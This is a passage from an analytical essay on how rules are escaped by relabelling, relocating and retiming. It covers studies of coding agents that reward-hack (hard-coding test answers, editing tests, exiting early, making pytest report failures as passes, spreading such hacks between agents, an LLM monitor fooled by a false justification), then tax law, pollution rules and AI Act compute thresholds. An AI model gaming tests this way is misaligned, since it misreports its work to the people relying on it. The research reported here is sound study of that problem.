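The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench, where agents had more tools and larger programs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

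### Hidden tests on solvable problems

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which an agent could solve honestly. The agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. They looked for failures on these tests, checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and asked language models to judge its program. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

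On the 145 problems with clear requirements, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote test answers into its program once. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. The other nine problems were ambiguous, because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem description. For one of them, any pair of numbers that met certain conditions was a valid answer, but the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex wrote in the answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but all three agents had a much higher rate on them than on the clear problems.

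Checking for edited files can detect a deleted test, which is a form of relocating, but the timing of the deletion matters. Gemini CLI deleted test files on 3.4 per cent of the clear problems after it had passed. Gabor and colleagues suggest that it learned in training to clean up its own test files. These deletions hid no fault, so a count of missing files would have overstated the number of escapes.

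The hidden tests were less useful than the researchers expected. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of the clear problems, but it passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, as expected, on only one of them. It failed visible tests on the other two. Some programs without hard-coded answers also failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.

This weakness matters for Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, who measure reward hacking as

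gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. A reference program passes both sets of tests, so the tasks are possible.

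Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the length of the reference program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and weaker models generally had larger gaps. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

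Some of these results came from obvious cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the tests. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent may make an ordinary mistake, such as writing joining and grouping code that works separately but fails in combination, and larger programs create more chances for such mistakes. The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't distinguish faults that an agent moved beyond those tests from honest errors.

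### Inspecting the code that agents deliver

Researchers can identify relocating more directly by inspecting the code. Ma and colleagues inspected code written by agents and found them putting the tested behaviour into a demonstration page while the requested library was unused or missing. GPT-5.5 did this in five of the six runs in which it could use the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in two of six.

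Three of those five GPT-5.5 runs used a prompt that didn't warn the agent against treating the tests as the goal. The other two used a prompt that described them as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the agent still built the behaviour into the page. In its sixth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and delivered a real library that passed 161 of the 222, similar to the libraries that agents built without access to the tests. This suggests that using the tests, rather than just having access to them, changed what the agent built, although one run is weak evidence.

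Claude relocated in two runs, both under the looser prompt. But even when it built a working library with the tests available, it dropped parts of the job that the tests didn't measure. In each run without the tests, it wrote ten or eleven test files and included the file needed to publish the library, but it did neither in any of its six runs with them. The experiment used only one task and two agents, so it shows that relocating can happen but not how common it is.

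Yao and colleagues examined a much larger set of 8,862 attempts by six frontier models on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, looked for requirements that an agent's program might have missed and wrote a new test for each suspected fault. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed. A second AI agent then checked that the test was based on a requirement in the task description, not just a detail of the reference solution.

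Of the 4,487 attempts that passed the official tests, 1,545 failed at least one of these new tests. Counting those as failures lowered the success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. Yao and colleagues' method can find faults on code paths that no official test runs, which is where relocated code might end up. But the 34.4 per cent of passes that they rejected include attempts that overlooked a requirement as well as deliberate hacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

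### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also copy each other's methods. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained four small models on documents about how pytest works. They then used reinforcement learning to reward programs that pytest reported as passing. All four models learned to cheat. The researchers looked for three methods:

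- Ending the run early with a successful exit status, which is retiming.
- Returning an object that counts as equal to any answer.
- Adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. This resembles relabelling, but it is tampering if the agent has no permission to change how pytest reports results.

Hu and colleagues confirmed a case only if the code contained one of these methods, passed under pytest, and failed a separate check that ran the program without pytest. Researchers can use this design to identify retiming, which they cannot do from a pass rate alone.

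Two of the trained models then served as sources of example programs. One mainly altered pytest's reports, and the other mainly ended the run early. Other agents received examples of a source's passing programs while working on different tasks. The table shows how often some of these agents submitted a confirmed reward hack after seeing ten examples.

| Agent | Examples from the source that altered reports | Examples from the source that exited early |
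|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues think the altered reports spread more easily because the configuration file looks like part of a normal test setup, whereas a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the task. A method that an agent can mistake for good practice may therefore spread further than an equally effective one that looks odd.

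In some chains of agents working on hard tasks, the cheating continued after its original source had left, even though each agent saw only the work of the one before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's early exits became more common along the chain, and the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

The researchers had deliberately trained the source models in an environment that rewarded cheating. The rates in the table measure what agents do after seeing several bad examples, not how often a team of agents would start cheating on its own.

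### Evidence from real repositories

Studies of working software projects avoid artificial tasks but provide less information about why an agent changed a test. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that changed test files, 36 per cent of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26 per cent of the others. They detected mocks by searching for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A manual check of 100 commits confirmed that 94 added a mock.

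A mock can stop a test from running the code it should check, but most mocks may be legitimate. The difference between agents and people could also come from the projects they work in. Suppose everyone adds mocks in 40 per cent of test commits in one project and 20 per cent in another. If agents make 80 of their 100 test commits in the first project and people make 30 of their 100 there, with the rest in the second, the overall rate is 36 per cent for agents and 26 per cent for people, even though both add mocks at the same rate within each project.

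Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by comparing agents and people within the same projects. They studied 114,134 accepted pull requests (proposed changes that developers review) from 391 Java projects. They detected no difference in how often new tests created mocks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The two studies also used different programming languages and counted mocks differently, so the second does not refute the first.

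Milanese and colleagues also found that pull requests with agent involvement deleted tests less often than those without it. Among pull requests that changed only tests, for example, an estimated 4.6 per cent of those with agent involvement deleted tests in a typical project, compared with 8.1 per cent of those without. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether the deleted tests had been failing. Reviewers may also have rejected the worst deletions before they could enter the data.

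A test can also stay in the suite but lose all its checks, after which it fails only if the code crashes. This happened to 0.79 per cent of the existing tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49 per cent of those modified in other pull requests. A few projects accounted for most of the cases, and some developers may have moved the checks into another function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

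Neither study counts tests marked as skipped or as expected failures, and there seem to be no published figures for these in agents' pull requests. A researcher could count new marks fairly easily, but would still have to check whether each one hid a new fault.

Accepted changes can also contain faults that both the tests and human reviewers miss. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 accepted changes that agents claimed made software faster. Fourteen altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover, though these may have been ordinary mistakes.

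### How researchers' categories change the results

How researchers define cheating can also affect the measured rate as much as the agent's behaviour does. Gabor and colleagues distinguish programs with the test answers written in from "heuristic" programs, which use a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all. A heuristic program might, for example, calculate the answer properly for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. On the clear problems, Claude Code wrote in answers 2.1 per cent of the time and used heuristics 20.7 per cent of the time. Its reward-hacking rate is 2.1 per cent under the researchers' definition, but would be 22.8 per cent if that definition included heuristics.

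METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied even more, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating runs. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, but it also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Relabelling a few runs can therefore change the estimate substantially.

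METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

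### Whether impossible tasks exaggerate the problem

Unlike most software tasks, the tests in ImpossibleBench cannot be passed honestly. Agents' behaviour varied greatly with the prompt and with whether they could ask for help, which suggests that the benchmark measures behaviour under particular pressure rather than a fixed tendency to cheat. Codex's record also suggests this, since it hard-coded answers once on 145 clear problems and four times on nine ambiguous ones.

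GPT-5's 54 per cent cheating rate on ImpossibleBench comes from tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so it does not predict how often the model would cheat in everyday programming. If 5 per cent of a company's tasks had such tests and an agent cheated on 54 per cent of them, those cases would make up 2.7 per cent of all tasks. To estimate the overall rate, the company would also need to know how often the agent cheats on the other 95 per cent, which ImpossibleBench does not measure.

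The results are still relevant despite the objection, because real projects contain mistaken and out-of-date tests. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier, possibly because an agent needs to understand a program before it can find a shortcut through it. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the cheating in a simple way.

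Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating on the original, solvable tasks, then read some of the runs the models flagged. Most of those runs did contain cheating, including edited tests and special-casing. The researchers did not estimate an overall rate from this check, and the language models had missed many known cheats on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, where Claude Opus 4 detected only 57 to 65 per cent. It once accepted an agent's claim to be preserving "backward compatibility", although the agent's change contradicted the task.

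## Writing definitions that are harder to leave

People who write metrics can make them harder to escape, but most fixes have drawbacks. The table lists features that make escape easier, with a fix for each.

| Feature of the rule | Escape | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a category by name or legal form | Relabelling | Define it by function or effect | Less certainty in borderline cases |
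| Lets the party being judged choose the label | Relabelling | Have a third party classify | Fees and delay |
| Lets each legal entity report only for itself | Relocating | Add in affiliates | Disputes over who controls whom |
| Stops at a border or a handover | Relocating | Count through the supply chain | Double counting, and blame without control |
| Measures on a date known in advance | Retiming | Use averages or random dates | More measurement, or less convenient measurement |
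| Lets one day decide which period an item belongs to | Retiming | Look at both sides of the deadline | Catches people with innocent reasons |
| Ignores tests that do not run | All three | Fix a list of tests that must pass | Someone has to keep the list up to date |

### Looking past the label

The landfill rule could cover "any material that the firm sends to landfill" instead of "process waste". Declaring 20 tonnes a by-product would then achieve nothing, because the new wording depends on what the firm does with the material. But the cap would also cover rubble from a demolished shed, which the regulator may not care about.

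Under the substance-over-form doctrine, American courts can classify a transaction for tax purposes by what it is, whatever the documents call it, without waiting for Congress to rewrite each rule. If a company makes a "loan" to its owner with no interest and no repayment date, and nobody expects the money back, a court can treat it as a dividend.

The economic-substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010, denies the tax benefits of a transaction that achieves little else. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Stiglitz's investor, who held two offsetting positions over the new year, would struggle to meet the first condition. A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 per cent, or 40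 per cent if they did not disclose the transaction.

Courts do not apply this test to every choice that saves tax, since Congress wants people to make some of those choices, such as using retirement accounts. The doctrines also work better against empty transactions than against ambiguous ones. A security that combines features of debt and equity has economic substance, but a court still has to decide whether to treat it as debt or equity.

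A third party can choose the label instead of the company being judged, provided the company cannot shop around for a favourable opinion, as Lehman Brothers did for Repo 105. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the classifiers and paying them from a common fund. The classifier still depends on the records it receives, and a company can mislead it by writing "restructuring" on an invoice for ordinary work.

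### Counting affiliates and suppliers

A rule that adds together all plants under common control removes the benefit of splitting one plant between two companies, but it needs a definition of control. If control means owning more than half of a company, an owner can keep 49 per cent and sign a contract that lets it make the important decisions. A definition based on who makes those decisions is harder to avoid but leads to more disputes.

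A measure that includes a firm's supply chain also covers companies the firm does not control. In Duchin and colleagues' study, many firms that sold polluting plants did business with the buyers afterwards. If a seller had to report the pollution from making whatever it bought, it could not lower its reported pollution by selling a plant and continuing to buy that plant's output.

This counts some pollution twice, but that is a problem only if someone adds the figures together. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a chemical into the air and its former owner buys 60 per cent of the output. The plant reports 100 tonnes and the former owner reports 60. The plant's figure is the right one for total pollution, and the former owner's is the right one for judging its products. A tax has to charge for each tonne once, so it would need to divide the 100 tonnes between them.

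Companies also object that they cannot control their suppliers. This is true of a corner shop, but a company that buys 60 per cent of a chemical plant's output can probably negotiate for the plant to install filters. A regulator can therefore require large buyers to report their suppliers' pollution while fining only the company that runs the plant. This gives investors better information, though it gives the buyer less reason to act than a fine would.

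### Measuring when nobody can prepare

Averaging measurements over time makes brief changes less worthwhile, which is why the Basel Committee proposed averages for banks. Measuring on random dates can achieve much of the same effect with no more measurements than a fixed schedule, which addresses the usual objection that constant measurement is expensive.

Suppose it costs a factory £1,000 a day to run cleanly, and an inspector measures its pollution one day in six. If the factory knows the dates, it can run cleanly only on those days and never pay a fine. If each day instead has an independent one-in-six chance of inspection, the expected fine for a dirty day is a sixth of the full fine, so running cleanly every day is cheaper whenever the full fine is more than £6,000. The inspector makes the same number of visits on average, but needs to be available at short notice and keep the dates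 secret.

The US wash-sale rule addresses trades timed around the end of the tax year. Without it, an investor who bought shares for $10,000 could sell them for $7,000 on 31 December, deduct the $3,000 loss, and buy them back for $7,100 on 2 January. The rule disallows the deduction if the investor buys "substantially identical" securities within 30 days before or after the sale. It adds the $3,000 to the cost of the new shares, raising it to $10,100, so the investor normally gets the benefit of the loss when selling them.

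To keep the deduction, the investor has to stay out of those shares for a month and risk missing a rise in price. This is a real but temporary change. The rule also applies to someone who meant to sell for good and then changed their mind. Relabelling is still possible, because an investor can buy a similar security that may not count as "substantially identical".

### Tests that an agent cannot drop

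For coding agents, the equivalent repair is a fixed list of tests that must pass, like reward C in the example with 20 tests. But an agent can still change the contents of those tests.

The developer can close that gap by restoring the original tests and settings before scoring, then running the tests from a separate process that the agent's code cannot alter. This process should also check that each test reached its final comparison, in case the agent's code ended it early. Hidden tests on the finished program can then reveal faults that the agent moved to places the listed tests don't check.

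A fixed list can penalize good work when the user's request makes a listed test out of date. Someone other than the agent therefore has to approve changes to the list, which takes time when a project's requirements change every week.

### Rules and standards

Functional definitions and anti-avoidance doctrines make the law less certain. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards.

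Rules generally cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and to get advice on. Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £50 to apply to each case, and a standard costs £100,000 to write and £500 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 2,000 cases. On Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore better for common situations and standards for rare or varied ones.

Escapes complicate the choice between rules and standards, because legislators may have to write another rule each time someone finds a gap. But replacing every rule with a standard would make honest people pay for advice about ordinary transactions. A sensible compromise is to use a rule for most cases and a standard for arrangements that satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. People near the line would still face some uncertainty, which is a drawback if their reasons are innocent.

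### What the EU AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act combines a rule and a standard. It places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. *Article 51* presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

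California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also uses a computing threshold. The table shows how clauses in the two systems affect the ways activity can escape.

| Clause | Escape it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU: counts training compute cumulatively | Relabelling later training as a new model | Computing that the guidelines exclude |
| EU: requires notice once a provider knows the model will pass the threshold | Retiming the notice until release | Low estimates within the margin of error |
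| EU: includes work done on the provider's behalf | Relocating training to a contractor | Changes by independent companies |
| EU: follows models into products sold in the EU | Relocating development abroad | Some purely internal uses |
| California: adds affiliates' revenue | Relocating revenue to a subsidiary | Retiming revenue into the next year |
| California: covers developers that have started training | Retiming coverage until training ends | Models planned to stay below the threshold |
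| California: requires a report on a "substantially modified" model | Relabelling a major revision as the existing model | Calling a major revision minor |

The details of the EU count come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They estimate the training compute of some large language models as

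C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

Suppose the developer also uses 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune the model and 1 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data. The total is then 10.5 × 10²⁴, above the threshold. The developer could not get back below it by calling the fine-tuned version a new model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

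The guidelines exclude the computing used to generate publicly accessible data, so publishing the generated data would lower the total for the same model to 9.5 × 10²⁴. This is relabelling in the broad sense, because it changes a feature of the data but not the training. Competitors could then use the data, which may make publishing it unattractive.

Another possible gap is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The provider has to count the computing used to generate private data for the new model, but not the computing used to train the original. This resembles relocating, because much of the computing behind the new model's abilities is attributed to the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend allowing for up to a roughly tenfold saving in computing when a developer reuses a model.

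They also point out that a developer can train a model less and let it compute more each time it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual per answer can typically save about 99 per cent of the training compute. Training compute really does fall, so this isn't a pure escape. The weakness is in v, because the law uses training compute to represent capability. The Commission's power to designate a model matters most here, because no list of what counts towards training compute would capture the difference.

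The guidelines also accept estimates within 30 per cent, so a provider whose true total is 10.5 × 10²⁴ could report 9.5 × 10²⁴. But the provider must use its best judgement and record its assumptions, so deliberately choosing the lowest estimate would be closer to false reporting than to an escape.

The rules guard better against retiming. A provider has to estimate the total before the large training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot get a model excluded by pointing to safeguards.

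### Changes by other companies and use in-house

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Three unconnected companies could each add 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in turn without crossing the limit, although together they would have added 90 per cent of the original compute.

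The limit is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act on a modification below the limit. But a lower limit might catch more of the significant changes. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about an American threshold, suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, because they found that performance improved measurably at about that level.

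The guidelines deal with relocation abroad by holding a company in the supply chain responsible for a model that ends up in a product sold in the EU. If a foreign developer supplies the model to another company outside the EU, and that company puts it into the product, the developer is normally responsible. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that sells the product is responsible instead.

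A model that only its developer uses is harder to classify. The guidelines treat it as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four legal arguments for covering internal use and possible objections, including an exception for scientific research.

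Internal models can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. This makes the boundary between internal and released models important, but it is not evidence that OpenAI kept the model in-house to avoid the law.

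### Which EU dates apply

The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The changes to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

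A provider that put its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This cut-off could have rewarded an early release. The guidelines treat later versions from the same training run as the same model, which stops a provider from calling an old model new but, combined with the later deadline, could also reward it for continuing to improve the old one.

The Commission has begun to enforce these duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the law required a summary, failing to publish one is ordinary non-compliance rather than an escape from the measured category.

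The threshold may be out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models could soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold would save some providers work, but would remove the presumption from models whose capabilities had not changed.

### What California counts

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* says the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. As in the EU, a developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by giving each stage of training a different name. The law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model,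 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so a developer cannot avoid it by delaying the end of training.

"Large" frontier developers have more duties. The National Law Review explains that a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Two affiliated companies with $300 million each would count as one large developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that affiliates could include major investors. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to avoid these duties by moving AI development into a small subsidiary, but it could also bring in a young company with little revenue because of who owns it.

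The clause still allows retiming. A company with $510 million of revenue could delay a $20 million contract until January and remain below the limit for another year. The $20 million would then count toward the next year's revenue, so a growing company could not postpone its duties for long.

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer might describe a large revision as minor. The law also explicitly covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that it does not define "extensively", a word that helps determine which uses count. Developers must summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but the law does not specify which changes require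 an earlier update, so a model could change considerably between two reports.

Reading the laws and studying training methods reveal these gaps, but there seems to be no public case of a developer arranging its training or revenue to escape either law.

### Two releases without safety documents

Two disputes from 2025 come closer to observed relabelling. Both concerned voluntary practices, because the EU duties and SB 53 did not yet apply.

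Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in April, about three weeks after the release. British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a public commitment to transparency, but Google said it was keeping its commitments.

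The public could already use the model, so "experimental" described Google's plans for it better than it described the public's exposure to risk. The label also let Google publish the card after the release. If the EU rules had applied, the label would probably not have delayed any duties, because under the Commission's guidelines a model is on the market once people in the EU can use it through a website chatbot, even for free.

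OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI later argued that the model raised different safety questions from a frontier model because it offered no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3.

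This argument is reasonable if a report is meant to describe risks that no earlier model posed, but weaker if users need to know how a particular model behaves. OpenAI said in *GPT-4.1* that people preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by the older GPT-4o 80 per cent of the time, so it was a substantial improvement in at least one area. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.96 on attempts by people to get around its safeguards but only 0.23 on an academic test of the same kind, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, which is information users could have used in April.

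Whether OpenAI relabelled GPT-4.1 depends on what "frontier" meant, and OpenAI was free to decide that. SB 53 would replace OpenAI's judgement with a count of the operations used to train a model. Outsiders still could not check the label, because OpenAI has not published the count for GPT-4.1. Kwon and Casper also note that SB 53 has no independent means of verification.
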